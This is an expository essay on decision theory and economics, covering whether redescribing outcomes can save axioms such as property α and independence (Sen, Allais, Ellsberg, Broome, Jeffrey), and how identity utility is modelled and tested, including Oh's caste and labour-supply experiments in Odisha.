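The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who gets first choice from a plate of cake. She likes cake but thinks it rude to take the biggest piece, so she takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, and the small slice when it holds only a small and a medium one.

The guest's choices violate property α, which requires anyone who chooses an option from a set to choose it also from any smaller set that contains it. She chooses the medium slice when all three are available, but the small one once the large one has gone. No ranking of the slices can produce both choices, because medium would have to rank above small in the first case and below it in the second. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this failure is more basic than a breach of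 transitivity, because a person must have a ranking before it can be transitive.

A modeller can remove the violation by including in each outcome what the guest leaves for others. "Medium, leaving the large one" and "medium, leaving the small one" are then different options, so the two plates have no options in common and property α does not apply to them. Alternatively, the modeller can label the slices by rank, so that the guest takes "the second-largest piece" both times. Baccelli and Mongin say that property α holds only by default under either description, but it does apply when the slices are labelled by rank. The plate of two offers two of the three options on the fuller plate, so property α requires the guest to take the second-largest piece again, and she does. However, these labels leave out how much cake she gets.

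In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what she knows about her host, rather than what politeness requires of her, as the extra slice did for the guest. Here the finer outcome is "tea at a house where people take cocaine".

In later work, Sen distinguished culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is the final result, such as the slice on the guest's plate. A comprehensive outcome also covers how that result came about, including who made the choice and what the alternatives were. Someone at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to hurry over and claim it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcomes differ.

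People who value the process of choosing can still choose consistently. Baccelli and Mongin apply a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura to the cake example. In this theory, a norm removes some options from each menu and the person chooses from the rest. Property α then compares only the permitted options. The guest satisfies this version because politeness forbids the medium slice when it is the largest. She would violate it if she took the small slice from the plate of three but the medium one after the host added a tiny slice. Politeness permits the medium slice both times, so it can't explain the switch.

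### The Allais paradox and regret

The French economist Maurice Allais designed his 1953 example to challenge the independence axiom. In it, someone draws one of 100 balls from an urn, with prizes measured in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought a reasonable person could choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a fortune, so she may be unwilling to risk even a 1% chance of ending up with nothing for a chance at 500. With C and D, she will probably win nothing whichever she chooses, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

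A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On balls 1 to 11, A is identical to C, and B to D. Independence requires her to ignore what two options share, so she must choose either A and C or B and D. A is better than B only if 0.11 × u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0), and C is better than D under the same condition, so no utility function for money can fit Allais's choices, however cautious the person is.

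The usual redescription appeals to regret. If she chooses B and ball 11 comes up, she has given up a fortune she was certain to get, whereas if she chooses D, she can tell herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. The modeller therefore changes B's outcome on ball 11 to "nothing, with regret". B and D now differ on that ball, so independence no longer requires the two choices to match.

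The regret has to be large, because it has only a 1% chance of occurring. If the utilities of winning 0, 100 million and 500 million are 0, 1 and 1.2, D is worth 0.12 and C is worth 0.11, so she chooses D. Without regret, B is worth 1.01 and A is worth 1. For her to choose A, regret must lower the utility of winning nothing by more than 1, which is the difference in utility between winning nothing and winning 100 million. If the utility of 500 million is 2 instead, the reduction must be more than 9. A modeller who knew her utilities from other gambles could ask whether she is likely to feel that much regret.

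Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, objects that redescription puts the value in the wrong place. People like A for its certainty, which comes from all the balls together and does not belong to the outcome on any one of them. The philosopher John Broome has replied that an outcome can have properties that depend on what might have happened. For example, a ship can be inflammable even if it never burns.

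### Rules for telling outcomes apart

If a modeller can always split one outcome into two, no choice can violate an axiom. Suppose an applicant prefers a post in Leeds to one in York, York to Bath, and Bath to Leeds. If we label each post with the one she turned down, "Leeds rather than York" and "Leeds rather than Bath" become different outcomes and the cycle disappears, although a money pump would still work on her.

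Decision theorists noticed this problem early. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under the regret defence "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on how we interpret consequences, the theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. If every possible choice satisfies the axioms, nobody can use them to correct their own choices.

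Philosophers have responded by proposing rules for when two outcomes count as different. Broome's rule separates two outcomes when some difference between them would rationally justify a preference, and otherwise treats them as the same outcome. It is reasonable to care whether one takes the biggest slice, so the guest's choices count as consistent. But James Dreier objected that a good reason for a choice may not be the person's own reason. If a guest took the medium slice and then the small one out of carelessness, her choices would be inconsistent, but Broome's rule would still count them as consistent.

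The philosopher Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, has a different objection to Broome's rule. Suppose rationality requires a man to be indifferent between two cups that are alike in every way that matters, but he prefers one and pays to get it. Broome's rule prevents his utility function from distinguishing the cups, so we would have to say that he violates expected-utility theory when he pays. Schwarz thinks it makes more sense to say that the man's desire is irrational but he acts on it correctly.

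A rule drawn from Dreier's work avoids both problems by treating outcomes as different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other. But it can be hard to find out what she prefers. The guest could tell us about her manners, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone facing Allais's choices would recognise her own thinking in the regret table. She might say that she avoided B because she would have regretted it, but this would not tell us which entries in the table should include regret. Baccelli and Mongin still consider this rule the best of those discussed, and would use Broome's when asking the person is impractical.

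Philip Pettit started from the idea that we want things for the properties we think they have. On this view, two outcomes differ if and only if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid, such as rudeness. Baccelli and Mongin question whether this rule is separate from one based on her reasons for preferring one outcome to another, because those properties are her reasons. A modeller should therefore reach the same descriptions either way. Thinking in terms of properties still has a practical advantage, because the same property can occur in many choices. If a guest gives up cake to avoid rudeness, we can check whether she also leaves the comfortable chair for someone else.

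### Triviality, incompleteness and isolation

Baccelli and Mongin argue that none of these rules addresses the main faults of redescription. They call redescription trivial because it usually saves an axiom by making it irrelevant. Once B includes regret, independence permits Allais's choices, but it also permits the opposite choices. They want the axiom, together with someone's choice from one pair, to imply that she will make the puzzling choice from the other.

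They also consider many redescriptions incomplete. Someone who chooses A and sees ball 5 come up has missed out on 500 million, and might regret that too, but the usual table leaves this out. Finally, they object that redescriptions are isolated from the rest of decision theory, which already has detailed theories of regret, disappointment and norms. They test each redescription by restating it within such a theory and seeing whether it still works.

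In Sen's cases, it partly does. Bossert and Suzumura's theory represents the norm explicitly, but the guest satisfies its version of property α only because the condition does not apply to her two choices. In the case of the woman invited to tea, Bossert treats an option as a set of possible outcomes. Before she hears about the cocaine, "go for tea" includes tea in either kind of house, and afterwards it includes only one. An ordinary ranking can then explain her choices, but the axiom again rules nothing out.

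Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails in the Allais case. Standard theories of regret compare options ball by ball. If ball 11 comes up, someone who chose B would have won 100 with A, and someone who chose D would have won 100 with C. Both have missed out on the same amount, so the theories assign them the same regret. The theories therefore satisfy the axiom but can't produce Allais's choices.

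Disappointment, by contrast, depends on how a prize compares with what the same lottery might have paid. B pays 139 on average and D pays 50, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B. Baccelli and Mongin judge each lottery by its worst case and say that this leads to Allais's choices, but by their own figures it does not for the second pair. Winning nothing is 11 below C's average and 50 below D's, so someone who looked only at the worst case would choose C over D.

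A model that averages over all the cases does better. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 are 0, 1 and 2, and we subtract 0.5 whenever the prize is below the lottery's average. Then A is worth 1, B 0.64, C −0.335 and D −0.25, so she chooses A over B and D over C, as Allais suggested. Baccelli and Mongin's general point still holds, because the value of a prize now depends on what the other balls would have paid, which the axiom rules out for money prizes. A defender can restore the axiom by counting "100, but disappointed" as a separate outcome, but then A and B no longer have the same outcome in any column, and the axiom is trivial again.

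Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, add an argument about timing. If the draw takes place in two stages and the first rules out balls 12 to 100, someone who chose B and someone who chose D now face the same gamble, with ten chances in eleven of winning 500. If both then win nothing, Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why only one of them should feel regret, because "bygones are bygones". But many of the values that broad models are meant to include concern the past. A man who visits a friend who no longer recognises him still cares about their history, and someone who gave up a guaranteed fortune may still regret that choice.

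Redescription comes closest to passing their test with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, although it should make no difference. They seem to prefer bets with known chances, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

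The more successful redescription separates uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about the draw. The person works out the expected utility of a bet for each possible urn, applies a curve to the results, and averages them. Suppose the two unknown balls are equally likely to be black-black, black-yellow, yellow-black or yellow-yellow, and the curve is a square root. Red then scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80, so the model predicts both choices. It does this by changing how uncertainty is described and how utilities are combined. The outcomes are still sums of money, so the model does little to support redescribing outcomes.

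Loyalty and identity seem most like the guest's politeness. People can often say which tie or principle matters to them, and a modeller can then work out what it would permit in choices they have not yet made.

### Utility as everything a person cares about

Schwarz thinks economists and philosophers are mostly using the same words for different projects. Economists want to predict consumer behaviour. They assign utility to material goods and assume that this utility does not depend on how people acquire the goods, which lets them derive results such as the law of demand. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are, so they need a utility function that covers everything the person ultimately cares about.

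Schwarz therefore accepts the charge that any behaviour can fit the theory. For any behaviour, we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and doing so is a good means to that goal. Schwarz concludes that redescription needs no substantive limits. He also objects to the word "redescription", because it suggests that a list of material goods is the correct description and any other description is an alteration of it.

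He denies that the approach is ad hoc, because a modeller can adopt a general rule before looking at any choices. One such rule is to treat an outcome as a complete world, including everything that would be true if the person chose a given option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consequences should technically describe the person's whole world, but that writers often leave out the parts a decision does not affect.

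This defence succeeds if "represent" means only reproducing a ranking. It is much less useful for predicting new choices. Two complete worlds are almost never identical, so we cannot use a person's past choices to predict the next one without further assumptions about what she cares about. Schwarz recognises this limit and says that if he wanted to predict behaviour, he would keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function. He cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who showed how to do this for Lara Buchak's rival theory, which gives extra weight to risk. In Pettigrew's version, the attitude to risk becomes part of the utilities and the rule for combining them stays the same.

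### Impossible outcomes in Savage's theory

Describing outcomes in more detail also causes a formal problem in Savage's theory. Savage defined an act as any assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and his theorem requires the person to rank every such act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an act that no one could perform, because it leads to a "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains.

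Values that depend on circumstances produce many more. Suppose that a tennis player is deciding whether to enter a match before she knows who her opponent is, and that the stronger player always wins.

| | Opponent is stronger | Opponent is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | Lost to a stronger player | Beat a weaker player |
| Stay at home | No match | No match |
| Impossible act | Lost to a stronger player | Lost to a stronger player |

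The bottom row includes a case in which she loses to a stronger player even though her opponent is weaker. If the outcome were just "lost", the row would make sense, since she could lose on purpose. The theorem needs rows like this because Savage compares outcomes by comparing acts that produce the same outcome in every state. Without such rows, he couldn't say how bad it is to lose to a stronger player. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a similar problem, because it requires people to rank a lottery that is certain to give "nothing, with regret at turning down a certain fortune".

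Faria reports that Broome acknowledged the problem but did not think it serious. The theorem needs a ranking of impossible acts, but the expected-utility formula does not, so a person may still maximise expected utility without one. Broome also thought someone could probably prove a similar theorem without this assumption, though he did not provide a proof.

Faria points out that the assumption that the player must rank every act also brings back Allais's original options. Someone facing the urn must then rank a version of B in which winning nothing causes no regret. This version shares its last column with A, so independence applies again. Since she chooses D over C, she must prefer the regret-free B to A. If she would still choose A, regret does not explain her choices and the violation returns. The impossible acts are awkward, but they are useful because they give the axiom choices to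 rule out. We could ask her whether she would choose B if a pill could prevent regret. A similar question is harder to ask about loyalty, because a pill that removed a man's guilt would not change the fact that he had deserted his friend.

### Jeffrey's alternative

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by treating states, acts and outcomes all as propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as "I enter the match" or "I lose to a stronger player". In his theory, a person ranks these propositions but does not have to rank contradictions, such as "I lose to a stronger player and my opponent is weaker".

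Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability V. If two propositions α and β cannot both be true, then

V(α or β) = [P(α)V(α) + P(β)V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)].

The desirability of a proposition is therefore an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the tennis player thinks there is a 15% chance that she will enter and lose to a stronger player (desirability −6) and a 35% chance that she will enter and beat a weaker one (desirability 4). Entering then has a desirability of (0.15 × −6 + 0.35 × 4)/0.5 = 1. If staying at home has a desirability of −1, she should enter.

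In exchange, Jeffrey's theory loses much of Savage's separation of belief from desire. In Savage's theory, a person's preferences determine her probabilities exactly, and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. In Jeffrey's theory, different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same preferences, as these two versions of the tennis player show.

| | Probability, version 1 | Desirability, version 1 | Probability, version 2 | Desirability, version 2 |
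|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters, loses to a stronger player | 0.15 | −6 | 0.06 | −15 |
| Enters, beats a weaker player | 0.35 | 4 | 0.49 | 2.86 |
| Stays at home | 0.50 | −1 | 0.45 | −1.11 |

Both versions rank these propositions, and every combination of them, in the same order. In version 1, she has a 30% chance of losing if she enters, and she would moderately dislike losing. In version 2, her chance of losing is about 11%, but she would hate it. A researcher could not tell from her preferences alone how much she fears losing to a stronger player.

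There are ways to restore the separation, but they have their own drawbacks. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved the main theorem for Jeffrey's theory, showed that preferences determine the numbers as tightly as in Savage's theory if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Mongin and Baccelli consider this restriction artificial. The philosopher James Joyce added a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the person thinks they are. This works, but it abandons the aim of deriving her beliefs from her preferences.

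Bolker's theorem also requires every proposition in the ranking to have a probability above zero. This is a problem in game theory, where players often have to consider moves they are certain no one will make. It is also a problem for some kinds of loyalty. If a woman is certain she will never betray her friend, the theory cannot represent how bad she thinks the betrayal would be.

### Is it still a theory of means and ends?

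In *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994), the philosopher Jean Hampton distinguished two views of what expected-utility theory describes. On David Gauthier's view, reason is purely instrumental, and the theory shows how to use reason to satisfy our preferences. On the other view, which Hampton found in Savage, the theory is a formal account of consistent reasoning and is not about instrumental reason. In a later chapter, *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), Hampton argued that the theory fails on the instrumental view. People break its axioms for reasons that seem sensible, which Hampton took as evidence that the theory is "too consequentialist" in structure.

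Redescription answers the complaint that the theory leaves out everything except consequences, but it weakens the instrumental view. Taking penicillin is a means to recovery, but a vegetarian who refuses a meat dish keeps to her principles by refusing it, so no belief about cause and effect connects the refusal to the outcome "having kept to my principles". If every act had its own value in this way, the theory could only check whether her preferences were consistent.

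She still reasons instrumentally when she is uncertain. If she thinks one of two soups is more likely to contain meat stock, she can use her probabilities to decide how to keep to her principles. But people may also value something about the uncertain option itself, such as the certainty of Allais's A. In *Instrumental rationality without separability*, Thoma (2018) argues that instrumental rationality permits more preferences than expected-utility theory does. The best instrumental argument for ignoring what two options have in common is that people who don't ignore it end up badly off by their own standards in some sequences of choices. Thoma replies that this depends on whether those standards include their attitudes to uncertain options. If someone values certainty for its own sake, we can't show that she has done badly just by counting the money she gave up to get it.

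## Identity as a term in the utility function

A broad model that includes "having kept to my principles" among the vegetarian's outcomes must also assign a number to how much that matters to her compared with dinner. Economists usually do this by adding a separate term for identity utility, which a person gains by acting in line with who they think they are and loses by acting against it.

Identity in this sense differs from reputation, which economists call social image. A man who turns down meat only when his friends are watching is protecting his reputation, while one who also turns it down when alone is protecting his idea of himself. Identity also differs from liking one's group. A football supporter may be fond of other supporters without having a view on how a supporter ought to live, and her reluctance to bet against the team is loyalty.

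It can be hard to tell liking and identity apart. In some psychology experiments, researchers randomly labelled people "odd" or "even". Participants were more likely to reward others with the same label, even when the choices were anonymous and did not affect their own earnings. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, took this as a sign that even an arbitrary label brings some idea of how people who share it should behave. Simply liking people with the same label would explain the choices just as well.

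### Akerlof and Kranton's model

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton gave a person j the utility function

U_j = U_j(a_j, a_−j, I_j).

Here a_j stands for her own actions and a_−j for everyone else's. Together they determine what she consumes, so without the last term this would be an ordinary economic model. The last term, I_j, is her identity or self-image, and it has a function of its own:

I_j = I_j(a_j, a_−j; c_j, ε_j, P).

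The term c_j represents the social categories she assigns to herself and other people, such as "woman" or "lawyer". P stands for prescriptions, which describe how members of each category should behave and what they should ideally be like. ε_j stands for her own given characteristics. Categories can differ in status, and belonging to a high-status one may improve her self-image.

Akerlof and Kranton illustrate identity utility with a stereotype in which the ideal man is muscular and does not wear dresses. A slightly built man loses some identity utility whatever he does, because his characteristics do not fit the ideal. A man who puts on a dress loses some through his own action, and other men who see him may lose some too, because other people's actions also enter the utility function.

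Akerlof and Kranton chose the word "prescription" because economists often use "norm" for a rule that people obey to avoid punishment. In their model, people follow prescriptions mainly to keep their sense of who they are.

Akerlof and Kranton's evidence that other people's actions affect identity is mostly illustrative. In a study of coal handlers at a power plant, Padavic reported that male co-workers tossed her back and forth and tried to push her onto the conveyor belt. Akerlof and Kranton also telephoned 70 households in Fremont, California, and described a carpenter who baits his firm's first female carpenter. Of those who answered, 84% thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine when a woman did the same job. But just as many thought it at least somewhat likely that he feared he could no longer joke around with his friends, and 80% that he feared his co-workers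 would tease him if he did not join in. The survey shows that people find the identity explanation plausible, along with several others.

### A job offer with an identity loss

Suppose a hospital offers a warehouse packer a job as a nursing assistant. Based on pay, hours and tedium, the hospital job would give him 60 more units of utility than his present one. But he thinks of nursing as women's work, and would lose 40 units of identity utility by doing it. His net gain is 20, so he accepts. If the identity loss were 70, he would refuse, and the hospital would have to improve its offer by more than 10 units to change his mind.

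Akerlof and Kranton also model how a second person may respond. Suppose the packer has a friend who shares his view of nursing and would lose 15 in identity utility if the packer took the job. The friend can restore his own self-image by mocking the packer, which lowers the friend's utility by 5 and the packer's by 30. Since 5 is less than 15, the packer can expect the mockery. His losses from taking the job would now total 70, so he stays at the warehouse. A penalty of more than 10 for mocking would deter the friend and lead the packer to accept the job, leaving the packer 20 better off and the friend 15 worse off.

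If the friend might not find out, the packer multiplies the loss from mockery by its probability, q. The expected utility of accepting is then 60 − 40 − 30q, which is positive when q is below two-thirds. Secrecy reduces the expected loss from mockery but does not change the identity loss of 40. A researcher can therefore look for identity utility by checking whether people still refuse an offer when nobody else will know their answer.

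### Actions as evidence about oneself

The packer knows exactly what he values. In a series of papers beginning in 2002, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled people who are less sure of their values. These people judge their own values partly by their past actions, much as they would judge a stranger's, so they have a reason to act in ways that will look good to them later, which economists call self-signalling. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review these models and the experiments on them, and describe Akerlof and Kranton's approach as based on preferences and Bénabou and Tirole's as based on beliefs.

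Self-signalling depends on imperfect memory. If a man could always recall exactly why he acted, the act itself would tell him nothing new.

Suppose a man is either deeply or mildly committed to a cause. A deeply committed man would never sign a statement against it for money. A mildly committed man has no objection to signing in itself, but he would like to believe he is deeply committed. Being certain of it would be worth 300 to him, and a 50% belief would be worth 150. When he chooses, he can feel which kind of man he is, but later he will remember only whether he signed. Before taking that memory into account, he considers the two kinds equally likely.

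If someone offers him 100 to sign, he refuses even if his commitment is mild. Signing would prove that he is not deeply committed, leaving him with only the 100. If all men like him refuse, he can refuse and still believe there is a 50% chance that he is deeply committed, and that belief is worth 150 to him.

At 200, half of the mildly committed men sign. A man who remembers refusing then has a two-in-three chance of being deeply committed, and that belief is worth exactly 200, so the mildly committed do equally well by signing or refusing. If they all refused, a refusal would leave each man only 50% sure that he was deeply committed, and that belief is worth less than the money. If they all signed, a refusal would prove deep commitment and be worth 300, which is more than the money. Above 300, all the mildly committed men sign.

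People do make such refusals. Bénabou and Henkel describe experiments in Pakistan in which researchers offered men about a fifth of a day's wage to anonymously tick a box expressing gratitude to the United States government. Between a quarter and a third turned the money down. In another study, 40% of the German university students sampled refused to click on "I support the destruction of the environment", although the only effect of clicking would have been to send €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Either model can explain these results, since clicking may break a prescription or may be unwelcome evidence about oneself.

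### Where the two models predict differently

The models treat people who are certain of their values differently. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, such a person suffers the full identity loss whenever he breaks a prescription, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's he has nothing to prove to himself, so self-signalling gives him no reason to follow it. Bénabou and Henkel observe that adolescents, recent converts and new immigrants are often the most zealous in affirming who they are. That fits Bénabou and Tirole's model, but converts may also be zealous because they want to convince their new community.

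Experiments on avoiding information provide a better test. In a 2007 study by Dana and colleagues, participants chose between $6 for themselves (option A) and $5 (option B). One option would give another person $5 and the other would give them $1, with either arrangement equally likely. Participants could click a button to find out for free which arrangement applied. When another group knew from the start that A would leave the other person with $1, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. But when participants had to click to find out, only 56% clicked, and 87% of those who didn't took the $6.

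A fixed identity loss for selfish choices does not explain this. Suppose a participant loses the equivalent of $2 if she takes the $6 and leaves the other person with $1. If she chooses A without looking, her expected utility is 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. If she looks, she can take the $6 when it does no harm and the $5 otherwise, which gives her 5.5, so she should look. But someone who is unsure how generous she is has a reason not to look, because she might then have to choose between a dollar and her good opinion of herself.

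Only 32 people decided whether to click in the original experiment, but a review of 22 studies with 6,531 participants found that about 40% avoided the information. Self-image seems to account for only part of this. When Exley and Kessler changed the game so that participants' own earnings were no longer at stake, many still did not click. They estimated that self-image caused between 19% and 34% of the avoidance, and some of the rest probably came from inattention or confusion. A defender of the preference-based model could also argue that the prescription forbids only *knowing* selfishness, so staying ignorant breaks no rule.

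People's responses to discounts on good deeds can also distinguish the models. In a large field experiment in China, a mobile phone company offered customers discounted cinema tickets and promised to donate to charity for each one sold. If buying a ticket added a fixed amount of identity utility, a bigger discount should always have sold more tickets. But when the donation was moderate, sales first rose and then fell as the discount grew. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts such a fall, because someone who gets a very cheap ticket can no longer tell whether she bought it out of generosity.

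Other evidence is less favourable to self-signalling. In one experiment, researchers gave people a bracelet after they had decided how much to donate, and paid some of them to bring it back intact two weeks later. The bracelet should have reminded them of their decision, so those who expected to keep it had more reason to be generous. They did not give significantly more than the others.

### Caste and job offers in Odisha

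The most direct test of an identity loss in a real labour market comes from rural India. In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2023) offered one-day jobs to casual labourers in the state of Odisha, where people associate particular castes with particular kinds of work. A survey of 151 men identified three tasks that local people linked to a caste (Oh 2021, the earlier working paper). Oh then paired each with a control task that required similar skills but had no strong link to any caste.

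| Task linked to a caste | Caste | Share who made the link | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing clothes | Dhoba | 72% | Washing farming tools |
| Mending leather shoes | Mochi | 97% | Mending grass mats |
| Sweeping latrines | Hadi | 84% | Sweeping animal sheds |

In a second survey, 209 men ranked seven castes by status. Of the three in the table, they placed the Dhoba highest and the Hadi lowest.

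The main experiment involved 630 men from these seven castes during the agricultural off-season, when they were finding only about two days of paid work a week. Every job paid 300 rupees, the normal daily wage, for five hours. The men would spend most of that time making paper bags, which has no link to caste, and the rest on an extra task done in private. There were eight possible extra tasks, including two further controls, and each could last 10, 30, 60 or 90 minutes. Each man therefore accepted or declined 32 offers. A random draw then picked one offer, and his answer to it took effect. If a man's preferences satisfy independence, he should answer each offer as if it were the only one.

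Oh varied the length of the task to separate the effect of identity from that of effort. A tiring or boring task bothers a worker more the longer it lasts, and ten minutes of it should bother him very little. But if the task is beneath his caste, he may suffer the whole identity loss as soon as he starts. Because he may also dislike starting any unfamiliar task, Oh compared each caste-linked task with its control, then compared that difference between men whose caste the task belonged to and men from other castes.

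The men accepted about 72% of offers both for their own caste's tasks and for the matching control tasks. They accepted higher-ranking castes' tasks 23 percentage points less often than the matching controls, and lower-ranking castes' tasks 51 points less often. Acceptance fell only slightly as the tasks got longer, so the men were mostly objecting to doing the work at all.

Unfamiliarity might explain part of the first gap, because people in Oh's background surveys had more experience with tasks linked to their own caste. But they had at least as much experience with lower castes' tasks as with higher castes' tasks, so unfamiliarity does not explain the additional 28 points.

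### Private and public choices

To test whether the men were worried about what their neighbours would think, Oh told men in randomly chosen villages that a village meeting would discuss their answers. Oh promised men in the other villages that all their answers would stay private except the one about washing farming tools. Each gap was almost the same in both groups, but the estimates are imprecise, and publicity could have changed either gap by around 15 points.

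The reasons the men gave for refusing caste-linked tasks also suggest that identity was the main motive. Half involved only identity, such as feeling ashamed or thinking the task was for lower castes. Another quarter involved both identity and other people's reactions, and only 7% involved other people's reactions alone.

Reputation may still matter in these villages despite this result. A man who would refuse on his own account will do so whether or not his neighbours find out, even if he also cares what they think. The two motives likely overlap, because people's own views about breaking caste rules in the first survey closely matched what they thought their friends and neighbours believed. Some men may also have doubted the promise of privacy, or cared what the surveyor thought. But an earlier study of labourers in the same state found that a similar promise made them more willing to accept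 wages below the going rate.

The experiment also cannot separate identity from religious belief. Caste rules have roots in Hinduism, and a man who thinks that sweeping a latrine would pollute him may be worried about more than his self-image. Oh treats such beliefs as working much like caste identity, because they also prescribe how a man should behave.

### Ten minutes for a month's pay

In a second experiment, Oh hired 106 men from two castes with no link to any of the tasks. After they had started making paper bags, each man could switch to another task for 10, 30 or 60 minutes for a bonus of up to 3,000 rupees. That was ten times the daily wage and close to what they would earn in a month at that time of year. Even at the highest bonus, 43% refused to spend ten minutes on tasks linked to other castes, compared with 15% for the control tasks.

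Most of the men who were willing to do the caste-linked tasks accepted a bonus of 30 rupees or less, which suggests that the work itself was not especially unpleasant. Only about a fifth of the men required a bonus of between 30 and 3,000 rupees.

A man who turns down 3,000 rupees to avoid a task must value the loss from doing it at more than 3,000 rupees, but his refusal doesn't show how much more, or whether any amount would change his mind. We therefore cannot calculate the group's average identity loss or predict how many men would accept 10,000 rupees. Not every refusal was about caste either, since 15% of the men turned down the control tasks at the same bonus. The 28-point difference is a safer estimate of how many refused because of caste, and Oh treats it as a minimum.

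The method may also have made refusing too cheap. The draw picked only one of 210 combinations of seven tasks, three lengths and ten bonus levels. If all were equally likely, refusing 3,000 rupees for ten minutes of one task cost a man about 14 rupees on average. In Akerlof and Kranton's model this makes no difference, because he would also suffer the identity loss only if the draw picked that offer. But if he answers partly to show himself what kind of man he is, every refusal gives him that evidence, even if the draw picks another offer. Self-signalling could therefore lead to more refusals here than a direct offer of the money would.

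The main experiment gives some evidence that the men did not exaggerate their reluctance to do other castes' work. Only 67% of those who were offered a job they had agreed to do completed it. They were more likely to drop out if the task belonged to another caste, so if anything, their earlier answers understated their reluctance.

### Objections to an identity term

Critics can object that modellers add some identity terms only after seeing a surprising choice. Akerlof and Kranton note that in 1970 about two-thirds of American women, or of American men, would have had to change jobs for the sexes to be spread equally across occupations. By 1990 the figure had fallen to 53%. They attribute much of the fall to changing ideas about men and women. They may be right, but they already knew about the fall when they built the model.

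Oh's experiment is much less open to the objection. Oh registered in advance the question of whether workers are more likely to turn down offers that conflict with their caste identity (*Caste Identity and Task-specific Labor Supply in Rural India*, 2019). Separate surveys determined which tasks belonged to which caste. The ranking of the castes was less settled, because Oh registered the design before the ranking survey was complete and later corrected the position of two castes. Under the original ranking, a task's belonging to any other caste has a larger effect and its belonging to a lower caste adds less, but the total is the same.

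Another objection is that people can choose and revise their identities. Amartya Sen argues that everyone belongs to many groups at once and has to reason about how much each should count in a given situation. Akerlof and Kranton partly agree. They allow people to choose their categories, within limits set by traits such as appearance and accent, and suggest that this choice may be the most important economic decision a person makes.

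A choice of identity is difficult to represent, because a new identity brings new preferences. Suppose an immigrant is deciding whether to become a citizen. As a citizen, she would rate staying in the country at 10 and returning home at 4. If she kept her old nationality, she would rate staying at 3 and returning at 9. These pairs of ratings come from two different utility functions, and the unit of each is arbitrary, so the fact that 10 is more than 9 doesn't show that she should become a citizen and stay. If we double the second pair to 6 and 18, keeping her nationality and returning looks better.

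A modeller can avoid switching between utility functions when an immigrant's identity changes by asking her to rank whole lives now, such as "a citizen who stays" and "a foreigner who goes home". If she has such a ranking, a single utility function can represent it, but she may be unable to rank those lives until she has decided who she wants to be. Bénabou and Tirole's model also avoids the switch, by treating a change of identity as a change in her beliefs about herself. This suits someone who discovers that she has felt at home for years better than someone who decides to make the country her home.

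In *Akerlof and Kranton on Identity in Economics* (2004), the economist John Davis criticises the treatment of identity as one argument in the utility function, and compares the psychology behind it with a sociological approach to identity. The worry is that identity is not a good like money or leisure, which a person can have more or less of, because it is supposed to describe who is choosing. If a person is a mother, a lawyer and a Catholic, a separate term for each identity does not explain how she combines them or what she does when they conflict.

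This is a serious problem if the function is meant to describe how she thinks. The labourers who turned down a month's pay probably did not think they were buying identity for 3,000 rupees. It matters less if the function only has to reproduce her choices or predict new ones, and both models make useful predictions. If the identity loss begins with the first minute of work, shortening a task should do little to make it acceptable, which is what Oh found. Self-signalling predicts that some people will avoid free information, and that large discounts can put buyers off a charitable purchase. Any of these predictions could have failed, as the one about the bracelet did.

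The predictions are better for groups than for individuals. Oh could predict which tasks the men would refuse more often, but in the second experiment their age, education and wealth did little to predict who would refuse. Men of the same caste, offered the same ten minutes of work, split between those who would do it for almost nothing and those who would not do it for a month's pay.

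## Loyalty, commitment and acts valued for what they express

Loyalty is an attachment to a particular person or group that leads someone to stand by them even when it would be easier or more profitable not to. A man who keeps visiting a friend who no longer recognises him may be thinking only of his friend, whereas a labourer who turns down a task because he thinks it is beneath his caste is protecting his idea of himself.

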